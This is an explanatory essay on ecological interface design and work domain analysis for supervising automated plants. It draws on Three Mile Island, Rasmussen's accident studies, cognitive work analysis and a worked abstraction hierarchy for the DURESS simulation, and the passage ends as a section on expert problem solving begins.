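# Ecological interface design and work domain analysis for supervising automation

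## Why operators need displays for events no one foresaw

Ecological interface design is a method for designing the displays people use to supervise complex technical systems such as power plants, chemical works and aircraft. In this work, called supervisory control, a machine runs a process and a person monitors it and steps in when needed. The engineers Kim Vicente and Jens Rasmussen developed the method in the late 1980s. Designers begin with a work domain analysis, which describes the controlled system and its surroundings (the work domain) apart from any task or user, and identifies the domain's constraints and how they link together. A constraint is a relation that holds while the system works as intended, such as a physical law, a purpose, a rule or the capacity of a pump. The designers then draw displays that let an operator see those relations and notice when one breaks, including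 in events for which nobody wrote a procedure.

### Three Mile Island

Just after 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, several pumps stopped at Unit 2 of the Three Mile Island nuclear power plant in Pennsylvania. Water carried heat away from the reactor core, and a pressure of about 2,155 pounds per square inch kept it from boiling. A tank called the pressurizer, which normally held about 800 cubic feet of water with 700 cubic feet of steam above it, kept that pressure steady. Operators learned to watch the tank's water level. As Dartmouth Alumni Magazine's *an extremely small malfunction and then something terrible happened* (1979) explains, a high enough level meant the system had enough water, and a low level meant it needed more.

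The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island (1979) reconstructed what followed. With the pumps stopped, the coolant heated up and expanded, and a relief valve on top of the pressurizer opened. It should have closed 13 seconds into the accident, but it stuck open. A panel light showed only that the electric power that opened the valve had gone off, and the operators assumed that the valve had shut. Pressure fell. Two minutes in, emergency pumps started automatically and poured about 1,000 gallons a minute into the system, while the level in the pressurizer kept rising. The operators feared that the system would fill completely with water ("go solid") and become hard to control. One operator shut down one emergency pump and cut the flow from the other to less than 100 gallons a minute.

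Between five and six minutes in, the coolant reached saturation, the combination of temperature and pressure at which water boils. Steam bubbles formed in the reactor and pushed water into the pressurizer, so its water level kept rising while the whole system was losing water. The operators responded by draining coolant. About 32,000 gallons, over a third of the system's capacity, escaped in the first 100 minutes. By 6:48, as much as two-thirds of the 12-foot core may have been uncovered. George Kunder, the unit's superintendent of technical support, told the Commission that he had never seen a high level together with low pressure and that the two had "always performed consistently".

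Vicente and Rasmussen (1992), in *Ecological Interface Design*, give the accident as an example of a procedural trap: a novel situation in which operators rely on their normal rules, but without the usual success. The level gauge was not broken and nobody misread it. The level had simply stopped standing for the amount of water in the system, and the operators did not know the conditions under which the rule held. (Vicente and Rasmussen describe the pressurizer as mainly full of steam. The Commission's account, in which displaced water filled it, is the one to follow.)

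The control room displayed the coolant's pressure and temperature, which together could have revealed that it was boiling, but the President's Commission found that nothing indicated this directly. Coolant stays liquid only while *P* > *P*sat(*T*), where *P* is its pressure and *P*sat(*T*) is the pressure at which water of temperature *T* boils. The operators had to make that comparison themselves, with more than 100 alarms going off in the first few minutes. Thomas Pigford, a nuclear engineer on the Commission, added in a separate statement that the range of the instruments was adequate for diagnosis. He blamed the displays, which covered only part of that range, and the procedures, which did not guide operators step by step from the available information to the problem.

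### Three classes of event

Vicente and Rasmussen sort events by how new they are to operators and to designers. Familiar events happen often, and operators have the skills to deal with them. Unfamiliar but anticipated events are rare, and designers have prepared for them by supplying a procedure, a decision aid or an automatic controller. Unanticipated events are new to operators and have no ready-made solution, so operators have to improvise one.

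Three Mile Island fits the third class imperfectly. The plant had emergency pumps that responded automatically to a loss of coolant, and the President's Commission concluded that the accident would have stayed minor if the operators had left them running. The danger was also known. Thirteen months earlier, a senior engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, the reactor's supplier, had described a similar accident in which operators mistakenly turned off the emergency cooling. He urged the company to send out clear instructions, but it did not. Derivan, who wrote *TMI Operators Took Actions They Were Trained to Take*, was the shift supervisor at the Davis-Besse plant on 24 September 1977, when an event there began in almost the same way, including a relief valve that stayed open. But none of this had reached the control room crew at Three Mile Island, who said that they had never met such a combination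 of events in the plant or in simulator training. "Unanticipated" is therefore best read as describing what operators have been given to work with, even though somebody elsewhere may well have imagined the event.

After the accident, most engineers who tried to work out what operators needed to see selected a set of events and determined the information needed to diagnose each one. Vicente and Rasmussen object that this procedure cannot, by definition, cope with an event outside the set. A longer list would help with the added events but would still leave others out, because designers fill it with representative scenarios that they judge likely and severe enough to matter. Before 1979, the industry had concentrated on breaks in very large pipes, which unfold so fast that automatic equipment has to handle them. It had paid less attention to small, slow leaks, where the outcome depends on the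 operators.

An incomplete list of faults can also do harm. Vicente and Rasmussen cite an experiment in which Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein gave people fault trees (branching diagrams of the ways a system can fail) with some categories of failure missing. Technical experts and novices alike tended to ignore the missing categories. In Smith's study of management decisions, people who worked from a deliberately incomplete diagram did worse than people who had no diagram. Neither study took place in a control room, but they suggest that a screen built around known faults may draw an operator's attention away from unforeseen ones.

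Good written procedures do not cover every situation either. In a study published by the US nuclear regulator, the NRC, researchers videotaped crews working through demanding scenarios. In a number of instances, the procedures did not fully address the situation, and the crews coped by assessing it and planning a response themselves.

### The accident review at Risø

Worry about unforeseen events predates the Three Mile Island accident. In the early 1960s, Rasmussen and his colleagues at Risø National Laboratory in Denmark were studying the reliability of reactor instruments and other plant equipment. They came to think they could not judge a plant's reliability without considering its operators. *The Human as a System Component in Nuclear Installations*, published in Technology's Stories, gives two of the reasons: a designer may fail to think of every combination of rare faults, and extra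 equipment to handle very rare ones may cost too much.

Rasmussen (1969), in *Man-machine communication in the light of accident record*, studied accident reports to find out what operators needed. He expected people to adapt so well to poor instruments that the defects would matter only in complex or stressful periods, and accident reports documented such periods. He reviewed 29 nuclear cases from 1959 to 1965, all with major consequences for the plant or its staff. Fifteen happened at reactors, nine at chemical plants that treated radioactive or fissile material, and five in hot cells, which are shielded chambers for handling radioactive material.

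Most of the accidents began during non-routine work such as initial operation, experiments or maintenance. Human action started roughly three-quarters of them, yet a slip of the hand was essential in only about three accidents, presumably because designers had allowed for slips. Rasmussen judged that in nearly all the cases, the operators could have chosen the right action and carried it out if they had known the actual state of the system. A British scheme that logged elementary faults in running plants attributed only 10 percent of them to people. Rasmussen inferred from the contrast that designers find human failures harder to foresee than technical ones, so human failures more often grow into serious accidents.

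Reactors shut themselves down after many kinds of mistake, which could have biased the reactor findings. Rasmussen therefore also looked at about a hundred air accidents, since an aircraft in flight has no such protection. Simple slips again played a small part. Most failures occurred when pilots had to adjust their procedures while weighing many things at once, typically when landing in bad weather using both instruments and the view outside.

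He concluded that a display's critical task is to help operators identify the condition of the plant in abnormal periods, when variables that do not matter on an ordinary day may become vital. He also noticed that operators tended not to trust readings that indicated a rare but dangerous state. He compared them to the French astronomer Lalande, who in 1795 recorded a point of light that had shifted between two nights, attributed the shift to his own error, and so failed to discover Neptune.

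Rasmussen warned that the nuclear cases were few and that his reading of them was subjective. A collection of accidents also leaves out the times when operators rescued a plant, so it cannot show how often they fail. The review also gives less support than later accounts suggest to the idea that accidents come from unanticipated events. Vicente and Rasmussen summarise it as showing that accidents arose from situations that designers had not anticipated or could not have. The 1969 paper covers non-routine situations, which is a wider category, and reports that in about a third of the nuclear cases somebody had failed to follow a prescribed procedure. In those cases, a designer had foreseen the danger. The review does support the conclusion, across both industries, that operators got into trouble when they could not tell what state their system was in.

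### From faults to constraints

The Risø group next asked what an operator would need to recognise a fault that nobody had described. According to Vicente and Rasmussen, the group reasoned that a plant's construction and purpose constrain how its variables relate to one another. The plant is normal when these constraints hold. A fault changes the plant's structure or functioning and breaks at least one of them, so detecting a fault means detecting a broken constraint.

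A water tank makes the point. If *M* is the mass of water in the tank, its rate of change must equal inflow minus outflow:

d*M*/d*t* = *F*in − *F*out

Suppose the meters show 10 kilograms a second going in and 6 coming out. The contents should grow by 4 kilograms every second. If they grow by only 1, then 3 kilograms a second are unaccounted for. An operator can see this discrepancy whether the cause is a cracked weld, a forgotten drain or a faulty meter, even if nobody foresaw that cause.

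The display must therefore include every variable in the relation, because an operator who sees the inflow and the contents but not the outflow cannot tell whether the balance holds. It must also cover every constraint that bears on the system's goals, since nobody knows in advance which one will break. Designers thus work from a list of relations, which they have some hope of completing because they built the plant, instead of a list of faults, which they can never complete. Vicente and Rasmussen admit that this works only as far as designers understand the system, and that putting the information on a screen does not guarantee that anyone will attend to it or interpret it correctly.

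### Skills, rules and knowledge

How people use such a display depends on how they are thinking at the time. Rasmussen distinguished three levels at which people control their behaviour, based on skills, rules and knowledge (SRK). Vicente and Rasmussen pair each level with a way of interpreting information.

An operator at a plant like Three Mile Island might use three kinds of behaviour in one day shift. In the morning she adjusts a flow by hand while watching a moving needle, hardly thinking about it. This is skill-based behaviour, and the needle's movement is a *signal*, a quantity in time and space that guides her hand directly. Around noon the water level drops below a mark and she starts a pump, as she has done dozens of times. This is rule-based behaviour, and the level is now a *sign*, a familiar cue for an action. Late in the shift the level is high while the pressure is falling,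 and no rule she knows fits. She has to use what she understands of mass, heat and boiling to work out how both can be true. This is knowledge-based behaviour, and the readings are now *symbols*, which stand for properties of the process and can be reasoned about.

Operators can read the same gauge as a signal, a sign or a symbol. At Three Mile Island, they read the pressurizer level as a sign when they needed to read it as a symbol.

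| Level of control | What the person does | Form of information |
|---|---|---|
| Skill-based | Makes practised movements | Signal |
| Rule-based | Acts on a familiar cue | Sign |
| Knowledge-based | Reasons from a model of the system | Symbol |

Skill-based and rule-based behaviour are fast and take little effort, but they work only in familiar situations. People can use reasoning to cope with new situations, but it is slow and prone to error. Vicente and Rasmussen cite an old experiment by the psychologist Egon Brunswik, in which people judged size either by eye or by arithmetic. More of the people who used arithmetic got exactly the right answer, but their answers varied more than ten times as widely as those of the people who judged by eye.

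People also prefer the easier levels, even when these serve them badly. In a Risø experiment by Erik Hollnagel, control engineers often treated a process as if it were physically laid out as shown on the screen, although the screen did not show the real layout. In 1969, Rasmussen recorded electronics technicians thinking aloud as they looked for faults. Even when an instrument's screen pointed closely to the fault, they used it only to pick a subsystem and then ran their usual sequence of tests.

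This habit would be hard to train away, and there is little reason to try, since it serves operators well on most days. In *Coping with human errors through system design* (1989), where they first proposed ecological interface design, Rasmussen and Vicente instead set out to support all three levels at once. Their 1992 paper adds that a display should not force people to a higher level than the task demands. If the cues on the screen follow the real constraints of the process, an operator who merely reacts to a cue will often do what they would have chosen after careful reasoning. Reasoning still needs its own support, because the level a person uses depends on their skill and the difficulty of the task as well as on the display.

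### The two design questions

Vicente and Rasmussen take two premises from control theory. The first is the law of requisite variety, that a complex system requires a complex controller. The designer, the machine or the operator therefore still has to deal with the plant's complexity even if the screen is made simpler. The second is that every good controller must be, or possess, a model of the system it controls. They cite this as a result from linear systems theory, so its extension to a person in a control room is more of an analogy than a proof. They apply it to the person and the machine together, so the display can hold part of the model and the operator need not remember all of it.

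From these premises Vicente and Rasmussen derive two questions that a designer has to answer. The first is how to describe the complexity of the work domain in a psychologically relevant way, which determines what the display must show. The second is how to communicate that description effectively to the operator, which determines the display's form. For the content they use the abstraction hierarchy, which describes one work domain at several levels, from its purposes down to its physical parts. For the form they use the SRK levels, from which they derive three principles of display design. They leave other problems, such as how a display should change with the situation and how an operator and a computer should conduct a dialogue, to other methods.

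## Choosing a method of work analysis

Before designers draw a display, they have to study the work it will support. Most techniques describe what the operator does, in what order and with what information, while work domain analysis describes the plant. The choice of technique determines which situations the display will cover.

### How work should be done, is done and can be done

In *Integrated System Design*, Naikar and Elix (2016) sort methods of work analysis into three kinds, a distinction they take from Rasmussen's work and a 1999 book by Vicente. A normative analysis sets out how people should do a job, and a descriptive analysis records how they do it now. A formative analysis identifies the limits that any way of doing the job must respect, and leaves workers to choose how to work within them.

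One example job is filling a water tank from 400 to 800 kilograms while users draw 6 kilograms a second. The supply valve can pass up to 10 kilograms a second.

- **Normative:** The analyst writes a procedure. Open the valve fully, wait 100 seconds, then turn it down to 6. The display needs a clock and a valve setting.
- **Descriptive:** The analyst watches experienced operators and finds that they ignore the clock. They start turning the valve down when the gauge reads 750, because turning it takes them 25 seconds. The display gets a mark at 750.
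- **Formative:** The analyst lists the limits, which are the tank's capacity, the valve's maximum flow, the users' demand and the balance between inflow, outflow and contents. Nobody can finish in less than 100 seconds, but an operator may fill the tank more slowly if there is a reason to. The display shows both flows and the contents together.

All three displays work in normal operation. If the tank leaks 3 kilograms a second, an operator who follows the procedure stops filling at 500 kilograms, and the tank then starts to empty. An operator who relies on the mark waits much longer, turns the valve down at 750 kilograms and sees the level fall again. Only the third display shows that water is being lost while the tank fills.

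Naikar and Elix object to normative analysis because changing conditions may never quite match the ones a procedure assumes. They find descriptive analysis useful but insufficient, because analysts can study only conditions that recur or that somebody expects. Descriptive analysis also requires a working system to observe. Naikar (2011), in *Cognitive Work Analysis*, recalls designing a team for an airborne early warning aircraft that Australia planned to buy but nobody had yet built. She had no crews to watch, and she could not write out their tasks in full because much of the technology was still undecided.

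Task analysis remains the better choice for predictable work with a settled procedure. If one order of steps is clearly safest, as in many start-up routines, operators need to know which step comes next and which reading belongs to it. A display that showed only constraints would make them work out the sequence each time. *A theoretical note on the relationship between work domain analysis and task analysis* (2007) treats work domain analysis as a description of the system being controlled and task analysis as a description of the activity of controlling it, and explains how an analyst can get from one to the other in a series of steps. Work domain analysis identifies everything about the system that anyone could vary, and a task involves only some of it.

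### The operator function model

Vicente and Rasmussen illustrated the same choice in 1992 by comparing the abstraction hierarchy with Christine Mitchell and R. A. Miller's operator function model. Both help a designer decide what information to display.

Mitchell and Miller's model starts with the functions an operator has to perform. It divides each function into subfunctions, then tasks, then single actions, and specifies how the operator can sensibly move from one to another. Several tasks may serve the same function, so the model does not prescribe one ideal sequence. Designers used it for a manufacturing system and for a satellite ground station, where operators had to pick the few relevant readings from a very large number.

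According to Vicente and Rasmussen, the abstraction hierarchy represents the structure of the controlled system, while the operator function model represents the operator's behaviour. An analyst therefore has to write the operator's decisions into the operator function model beforehand, which is impossible for an event that nobody expects. In a paper with Saisi, Mitchell made a similar distinction between her operator function model, which covered normal operation and predictable faults, and Rasmussen's work, which addressed novel situations.

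Vicente and Rasmussen advocate ecological interface design, but they acknowledge in their comparison that the operator function model answers questions it leaves open, such as how to divide data among screens and how the display should change as the operator's task changes. They call the two complementary. They suggest that the operator function model will probably be more useful in highly proceduralised work, and the abstraction hierarchy where unanticipated events threaten safety, though they add that nobody had researched the matter.

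### The five phases of cognitive work analysis

Work domain analysis is the first phase of cognitive work analysis (CWA), a formative framework in which each phase deals with a different source of limits on what people can do. Rasmussen, Pejtersen and Schmidt (1990), in *Taxonomy for Cognitive Work Analysis*, trace CWA to years of field studies in process plants, electronics workshops, libraries, hospitals and factories.

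| Phase | Question | Product | What it adds to a display |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work domain analysis | What purposes, laws, functions and equipment limit everyone's actions? | Abstraction hierarchy | The variables and relations to show |
| Control task analysis | What needs deciding or doing, and in which situations? | Decision ladder | Which information an operator needs together |
| Strategies analysis | In what different ways can someone do it? | Information flow map | Support for several ways of working |
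| Social organisation and cooperation analysis | Who can do which part? | The earlier models, divided among people and machines | What each person's screen must contain |
| Worker competencies analysis | What can people perceive, remember and work out? | Skills, rules, knowledge (SRK) levels | The form of the information |

The decision ladder of the second phase is a template for the steps between noticing that something needs attention and acting on it. Naikar reproduces one for an uncrewed aircraft on maritime surveillance. Suppose bad weather lies ahead of it:

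1. **Alert.** Something prompts the operator to ask whether there is a threat to the aircraft.
2. **Observe.** The operator collects data such as altitude, heading, fuel level and the position of the destination.
3. **Identify the state.** From these data the operator works out where the aircraft is heading, how far it has to go and whether it is making efficient progress.
4. **Predict consequences.** The operator considers the options, such as a new route or a new destination, and what would follow from each.
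5. **Evaluate.** The aircraft should arrive both safely and efficiently. If a detour is safer but slower, the operator has to decide which goal comes first.
6. **Choose a target state.** The operator decides, for example, that the route should change.
7. **Define the task.** The operator finds a route that will get the aircraft there safely.
8. **Plan and execute.** The operator works out the steps and carries them out.

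Analysts draw the steps as a ladder with two legs. The operator climbs one leg while working out what is happening, weighs goals at the top, and descends the other leg while planning and acting. Experienced people rarely go through every step. They recognise a situation and go straight to a familiar task or procedure, which Rasmussen calls rule-based behaviour. The operators at Three Mile Island took such a shortcut when they responded to a high water level by cutting the flow of water without establishing that the coolant was boiling. The ladder shows designers what information an operator must see together. At the third step above, for instance, fuel and distance to the destination should appear side by side.

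Strategies analysis describes the different ways a person could get from one step of the ladder to the next, which the ladder itself does not specify. Naikar gives the example of electronics technicians diagnosing a faulty instrument. A technician may recognise a pattern of readings from an earlier fault. Or the technician may guess at a fault, work out what readings it would produce and compare them with the real ones, guessing again if they do not match. Technicians tended to avoid the second strategy because it takes so much effort. A study that only described what technicians do might leave it out, but strategies analysis covers every possible strategy, including those that people neglect. A display that calculated the expected readings would do much of the work, and technicians could then switch to this strategy when pattern recognition failed.

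The fourth phase divides the work among people and machines by assigning them parts of the earlier models. For example, one person might handle the observing steps on a decision ladder and another the planning steps. The fifth phase uses the SRK levels to decide what form the information should take. The original version of ecological interface design uses only the first and fifth phases.

### Setting the boundary

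An analyst also has to decide where the work domain ends. Naikar defines the domain as the relatively permanent features of people's physical, social or cultural surroundings that limit what they can do, so the analyst can leave out any feature that doesn't affect anyone's possible actions.

Three Mile Island illustrates the danger of a narrow boundary. A model of the pressurizer alone would have missed the water shortage, because the pressurizer held plenty of water during the accident and the shortage appears only in a balance for the whole cooling system. A boundary that is too wide, such as one that includes the regional electricity market, would add many relations that the crew could neither observe nor influence in an emergency. The analysis would take longer, and the screen would have less space for the relations that matter.

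A work domain model sometimes needs to extend beyond the physical edge of the equipment. In *Boundary, Purpose, and Values in Work-Domain Models*, Burns, Bryant and Chalmers (2005) extended the basic method to analyse command and control on a Canadian Halifax-class frigate. A frigate's crew must deal with ships and aircraft that it does not command, so a model that ended at the hull would omit much of what limits the crew's actions.

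A similar question is whether a work domain model can include automatic controllers. Vicente defined the work domain as the system being controlled, independent of any particular worker or automation, and some analysts took this to mean that a model must leave controllers out. Naikar reads him differently and thinks the model can include a controller's permanent properties but not its behaviour.

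Naikar also warns against drawing the boundary around a job title. For the design of a nuclear plant's control panel, Burns and Vicente built a separate model for each of five interested parties, including the structural engineers, the customer and the management. The parties' concerns overlapped in practice, but separate models could not represent the overlap. Rasmussen and colleagues avoided this problem when they modelled hospital treatment. They first modelled the patient's private life and health, and the hospital's work of cure, care and administration, without reference to who did what. They then marked which parts concerned whom. The markings show that nurses deal with cure, care and administration, and that several other groups are also concerned with care. If the hospital moves a duty from head nurses to assistants, the markings change but the model of the work domain stays the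 same.

### The cost of a full analysis

CWA takes a lot of time. Cummings, Tappan and Mikkelsen (2013), in *One Work Analysis, Two Domains*, note that even work domain analysis can require extensive interviews, observation and document review, and they looked for a way to use one analysis for two domains. The later phases add more work. For a planned Australian maritime surveillance aircraft, Elix and Naikar needed eight decision ladders to cover the activities alone.

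The method is also hard to learn and to perform well, which Naikar considers an obstacle to its wider use. In *Work Domain Analysis*, Naikar, Hopcroft and Moylan presented a guide to the first phase as a series of steps, with an ordinary home as the example. Naikar later replaced the steps with questions to consider in any order, because experienced analysts move back and forth.

Few analysts complete every phase of cognitive work analysis, which is unsurprising given the effort required. Naikar observes that by far the most work has gone into the first phase. In *Using cognitive work analysis to explore activity allocation within military domains*, Jenkins, Stanton and colleagues similarly find that military studies concentrate on the first two phases and cover social and organisational limits much less. Critics can fairly object that a framework is much less useful if its users rarely get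 past the early phases. A display built from the first phase alone may contain the right variables without indicating when an operator needs them or which operator should have them.

In reply, Jenkins, Stanton and colleagues (2008) took a small simulated command-and-control task through all five phases to show how each one builds on the others. From the fourth phase they derived requirements for screens that could be customised for different roles, which the first phase could not have supplied. This shows that the phases fit together, but a small simulation gives little evidence of whether a full analysis of a real system is worth the effort. There is also a case for stopping after the first phase, which covers unanticipated events most directly because it describes the system without reference to any situation. Naikar and Elix accept that a project short of time may have to rely on that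 phase alone.

### Teams that reorganise themselves

The fourth phase also has a weakness. In Vicente's example, a surgeon and an anaesthetist divide the work one way before an operation and another way during it. Naikar and Elix point out that this describes arrangements people already use in recurring situations, whereas in an emergency a team may need one that nobody has used before. They cite a field study of US Navy aircraft carriers by Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts, who found a rigid chain of command on paper but a much looser one during complex operations, when junior sailors made critical decisions without approval and roles shifted with circumstances.

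Naikar and Elix therefore extend the formative approach to the team. They look for limits on who can do what that hold in every situation, using six criteria: regulations, safety, access to information and controls, people's competencies, the need for coordination, and workload. The first four tend to give firm limits, but coordination and workload seldom do, since a crew may accept a heavy load for a while when necessary.

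On the maritime surveillance aircraft, regulations require the captain to be one of the two flying crew, so only those two can take on work that needs the captain's authority, such as arming weapons. Safety requires at least two people to share responsibility for piloting. Only someone at a window can look for targets by eye, which restricts that job to four stations. With one person at each station, any one or more of them can keep watch, so *n* stations allow 2ⁿ − 1 arrangements. The two flying crew allow 3, and all four stations allow 15. For the whole aircraft and all its work, Naikar and Elix estimate about 10²⁷ arrangements.

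Designers use a diagram of work organisation possibilities to record the work each person *can* do, so they do not need to list these arrangements. They then give each station the information needed for all of that work. If an electrical failure disables the sensors, for instance, the crew can put extra people at the windows, even though no designer planned for that. Designers also use the diagram to plan training, team roles and automation, so that a screen does not rule out an arrangement that the training allows. Naikar and Elix call this integrated system design. Its drawback is that people need displays and training for work they may seldom do. Naikar and Elix suggest easing this load with decision aids and on-the-job training.

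The evidence for this approach is still thin. The Royal Australian Air Force did adopt Naikar's earlier, more limited team design for the early warning aircraft, and the analysis led the defence department to change the aircraft's specifications before it signed a contract, at no extra cost. Experts judged the design better than the alternatives they had considered, but nobody tested it against them. Naikar and Elix acknowledge that they have demonstrated integrated system design only as a concept, and that its feasibility in industry has not yet been established.

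## Building an abstraction hierarchy, with a worked example

In *The Ecology of Human-Machine Systems II*, Vicente and Rasmussen (1990) built an abstraction hierarchy for DURESS (Dual Reservoir System Simulation), a small simulated plant that researchers later used to test ecological displays.

DURESS heats and delivers water. Two feedwater streams, A and B, supply two reservoirs, and each stream has one pump and three valves. Each reservoir has a heater and an outlet, and external demand determines how much water leaves. The operator sets the six valves, two pumps and two heaters. The goals are to keep Reservoir 1 at 40 °C and Reservoir 2 at 20 °C, with enough water in each to meet the demand. Every control acts with a delay. The operator can damage a reservoir by heating it while empty or letting it overflow.

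### The five levels

Analysts of process plants usually use five levels.

| Level | What it describes | In DURESS |
|---|---|---|
| Functional purpose | What the system is for | Water at 40 °C and 20 °C, in the amounts demanded |
| Abstract function | The intended flows of mass, energy, information or value | Mass and energy entering, collecting in and leaving each reservoir |
| Generalized function | The basic functions that produce those flows | Supplying, storing and removing water; heating and cooling |
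| Physical function | The components, their settings and their connections | Pumps, valves, heaters and reservoirs |
| Physical form | The appearance and location of the components | Where each pump, valve, heater and reservoir is, and what it looks like |

Each level describes the whole plant in different terms, so a physicist could follow the second row without knowing whether the plant contains pumps, and a plumber could use the fifth without knowing what the water is for. Vicente and Rasmussen take this idea from the systems theorists Mesarovic, Macko and Takahara, who called it a stratified hierarchy. The upper levels set requirements that the lower levels have to meet, and the behaviour of the lower levels determines what happens above. The reason for a component is therefore found in the levels above it. DURESS has a heater, for example, because the water must be warm. The effects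 of a fault spread up the hierarchy, so a failed heater disturbs the heating function, then the energy balance, and finally the temperature.

The same part of a system can have different descriptions at different levels of the hierarchy. At the level of abstract function, Vicente and Rasmussen describe the feedwater as a source of energy, because even cool water carries some heat into the reservoir. At the level of generalized function, they describe it as a source of cooling, because it is colder than the water already there. Both descriptions are correct, but an operator who wants to lower the temperature needs the second.

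### Means-ends links and part-whole links

A means-ends link joins an item to one on the level above or below. To test a link, an analyst picks any item and calls it the *what*. The linked items above should be the reasons it is there (*why*), and those below should be the means the plant uses to achieve it (*how*). For example, the plant needs heating in Reservoir 1 (what) to keep the energy balance at the right point (why), and provides it with Heater 1 (how). These labels depend on the starting item, so if the analyst starts from Heater 1, heating becomes the why.

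One item often has several links. A reservoir stores both water and heat, and either feedwater stream can supply either reservoir. A tree with one parent for each item would leave these links out.

A part-whole link, by contrast, connects a thing to its parts. Feedwater stream A consists of a pump and three valves. The stream and the valves are both equipment, so both belong at the level of physical function, and describing the valves only adds detail. A valve is linked to the stream as a part and to the function of supplying water as a means.

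The distinction matters when an operator is looking for the cause of a problem. Suppose the temperature in Reservoir 1 is wrong. The means-ends links lead to everything that could affect it: Heater 1, the outlet and the parts of both feedwater streams that supply the reservoir. A part-whole diagram might group the valves and pump of stream A together and put Heater 1 in another branch, so an operator who searched the first branch thoroughly would still miss the heater. Vicente and Rasmussen's main argument for means-ends links is that any hierarchy lets a person look at less detail at once, but only one built on goals ensures that the remaining details are relevant to the problem.

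### The mass and energy balances

The level of abstract function contains the equations that the plant obeys. For one reservoir, the mass balance is

d*V*/d*t* = (*W*in − *W*out) / *ρ*

where *V* is the volume of water, *t* is time, *W*in and *W*out are the masses of water entering and leaving each second, and *ρ* is the density of water.

Vicente and Rasmussen describe the energy balance in words: it has the same form as the mass balance, with two sources, the feedwater and the heater. Written out, it is

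d*E*/d*t* = *c*p*W*in*T*in + *Q* − *c*p*W*out*T*

where *E* is the energy stored in the water, *c*p is the specific heat of water (the energy that warms one kilogram by one degree), *T*in is the temperature of the feedwater, *T* is the temperature of the reservoir and *Q* is the heater's power. The equation counts energy from 0 °C and assumes that the water is well mixed and that no heat escapes through the walls.

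A third equation connects the two balances:

*T* = *E* / (*ρc*p*V*)

Temperature depends on energy per unit of mass, so the temperature goal is linked to both the mass and energy balances, while the volume goal is linked only to the mass balance. Changing the volume may therefore upset the temperature, but changing the heating does not affect the volume, so the operator should settle the volume first. When Moray, Lootsteen and Pajak had people control a similar system, most of them had worked this out after 12 trials.

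The hierarchy also contains two couplings that the designers could have avoided. Each feedwater stream brings in both mass and energy, so changing its flow affects both balances. Because either stream can feed either reservoir, an operator who adjusts a valve for one reservoir may disturb the other. A separate stream for each reservoir would remove that side effect, but then a blocked pump would cut off a reservoir completely. Unlike a piping diagram, the links in the hierarchy show an operator which side effects come from physics and which from the plant's design.

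### Two worked examples

The numbers in these examples are illustrations and do not come from the DURESS papers.

Water enters Reservoir 1 at 10 units a second and leaves through the outlet at 8, so the volume should rise by 2 units every second. Instead it stays the same, so 2 units a second must be leaving some other way, unless a meter is wrong.

The users still get their 8 units, so the plant is meeting the demand. The temperature doesn't change either, because the escaping water takes its share of the heat with it. An operator who checked only the two goals would conclude that nothing was wrong. The operator can detect the leak only by comparing the inflow, the outflow and the change in volume.

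**Heating the water.** Feedwater enters Reservoir 1 at 10 °C and 5 kilograms a second, and the same amount leaves at 40 °C. The volume and the temperature are both steady, so the energy balance reduces to

*Q* = *c*p*W*(*T* − *T*in)

where *W* is the common flow. With *c*p = 4.186 kilojoules per kilogram per degree, *Q* = 4.186 × 5 × 30, or about 628 kilowatts.

Now demand rises, and the operator increases both flows to 6 kilograms a second without changing the heater setting. The same 628 kilowatts has to warm more water, so the reservoir settles at 35 °C. The temperature drop is one of the side effects described above, and no equipment has failed. The operator needs about 753 kilowatts to get back to 40 °C.

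A fault could produce a similar reading. Suppose the flows stay at 5 kilograms a second and the heater setting still corresponds to 628 kilowatts, but the temperature falls and settles at 34 °C. Water at that flow and temperature accounts for only about 502 kilowatts, so about 126 kilowatts are missing. The heater may be delivering less than its setting indicates, or heat may be escaping. The reservoir is 5 or 6 degrees too cold in both the earlier example and this one, but the operator can tell them apart by checking the energy balance, which fails only in this one.

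An operator can follow the hierarchy downwards to find the cause of a problem. Vicente and Rasmussen give the example of an unexpected temperature in Reservoir 1. If the volume has changed, the operator should examine the mass balance. If it has not, the operator should examine the energy balance and see whether the energy coming in or going out has changed. If the energy coming in has changed, the operator checks the heater and the feedwater. After three comparisons, the operator has ruled out most of the plant.

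### Why a display needs every constraint

These examples rest on the argument from the leaking tank. A fault breaks a constraint, and an operator can detect the break only by seeing every variable in that constraint. Because nobody knows in advance which constraint will break, the display has to cover every constraint that bears on the plant's goals.

A leak can't break the law of conservation of mass, because water that leaves through a crack still exists. The leak breaks the designers' balance equation, which combines the law with the assumption that water leaves only through the outlet. The equation would hold again if the analyst added a term for the leak, so Vicente and Rasmussen can maintain both that faults break constraints and that conservation laws always hold. An operator can therefore rely on the law even when the plant has changed, and the mismatch in the equation shows how much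 it has changed.

Engineers had already built machines that work this way. Vicente and Rasmussen point to a program by Davis that looked for faults in digital circuits. It had no list of known faults. It compared the values that a working circuit should produce with those it measured, and could therefore diagnose faults that neither it nor its programmer had met before. Control engineers use the same comparison, and call the difference between expected and measured values a residual. For the mass balance in DURESS, the residual is

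*r* = (*W*in − *W*out) / *ρ* − d*V*/d*t*

It is zero in normal operation and 2 units a second in the leak example. Control engineers tried to automate detection, diagnosis and correction together. Ecological interface design gives the comparison to a person, who may know things the model leaves out, for example that somebody was working on a pipe that morning.

However, the argument applies only to faults that affect the running process. If pump B seizes while it is switched off, every balance still holds, and the operator learns of the fault only when trying to start the pump. Two faults can also cancel each other out. If the leak takes 2 units a second and the inflow meter reads 2 units too low, the figures on the screen still agree.

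Detecting a fault is also easier than explaining it, because a cracked wall, an open drain and a bad meter can all produce the same residual. Vicente and Rasmussen concede that a fault may make a property important that the designers never put on the display. They imagine a person who ties shoes by remote control, with meters for the position of each lace. If a lace snaps, the person needs to know its tension, which no meter shows. They reply that physical laws and the plant's original design still limit the available remedies, and that the hierarchy contains both. This is a good reason to expect the operator to have a way to respond, but a weaker reason to expect the operator to find the cause.

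The argument shows what an operator could work out from a display, but not what an operator will notice or believe. It is therefore hard to accept Vicente and Rasmussen's view that designers should judge a display's content by analysis alone and use experiments only to settle its form. Designers can find a missing variable through analysis, but they can't tell that way whether people will do better once they have it. Vicente himself later tested this with DURESS.

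### Whether experts think in levels

Vicente and Rasmussen also claim that the hierarchy suits the way people solve problems. If so, when people talk as they work, an observer should be able to match their statements to levels of the hierarchy, and should find that people start near the top and move down.

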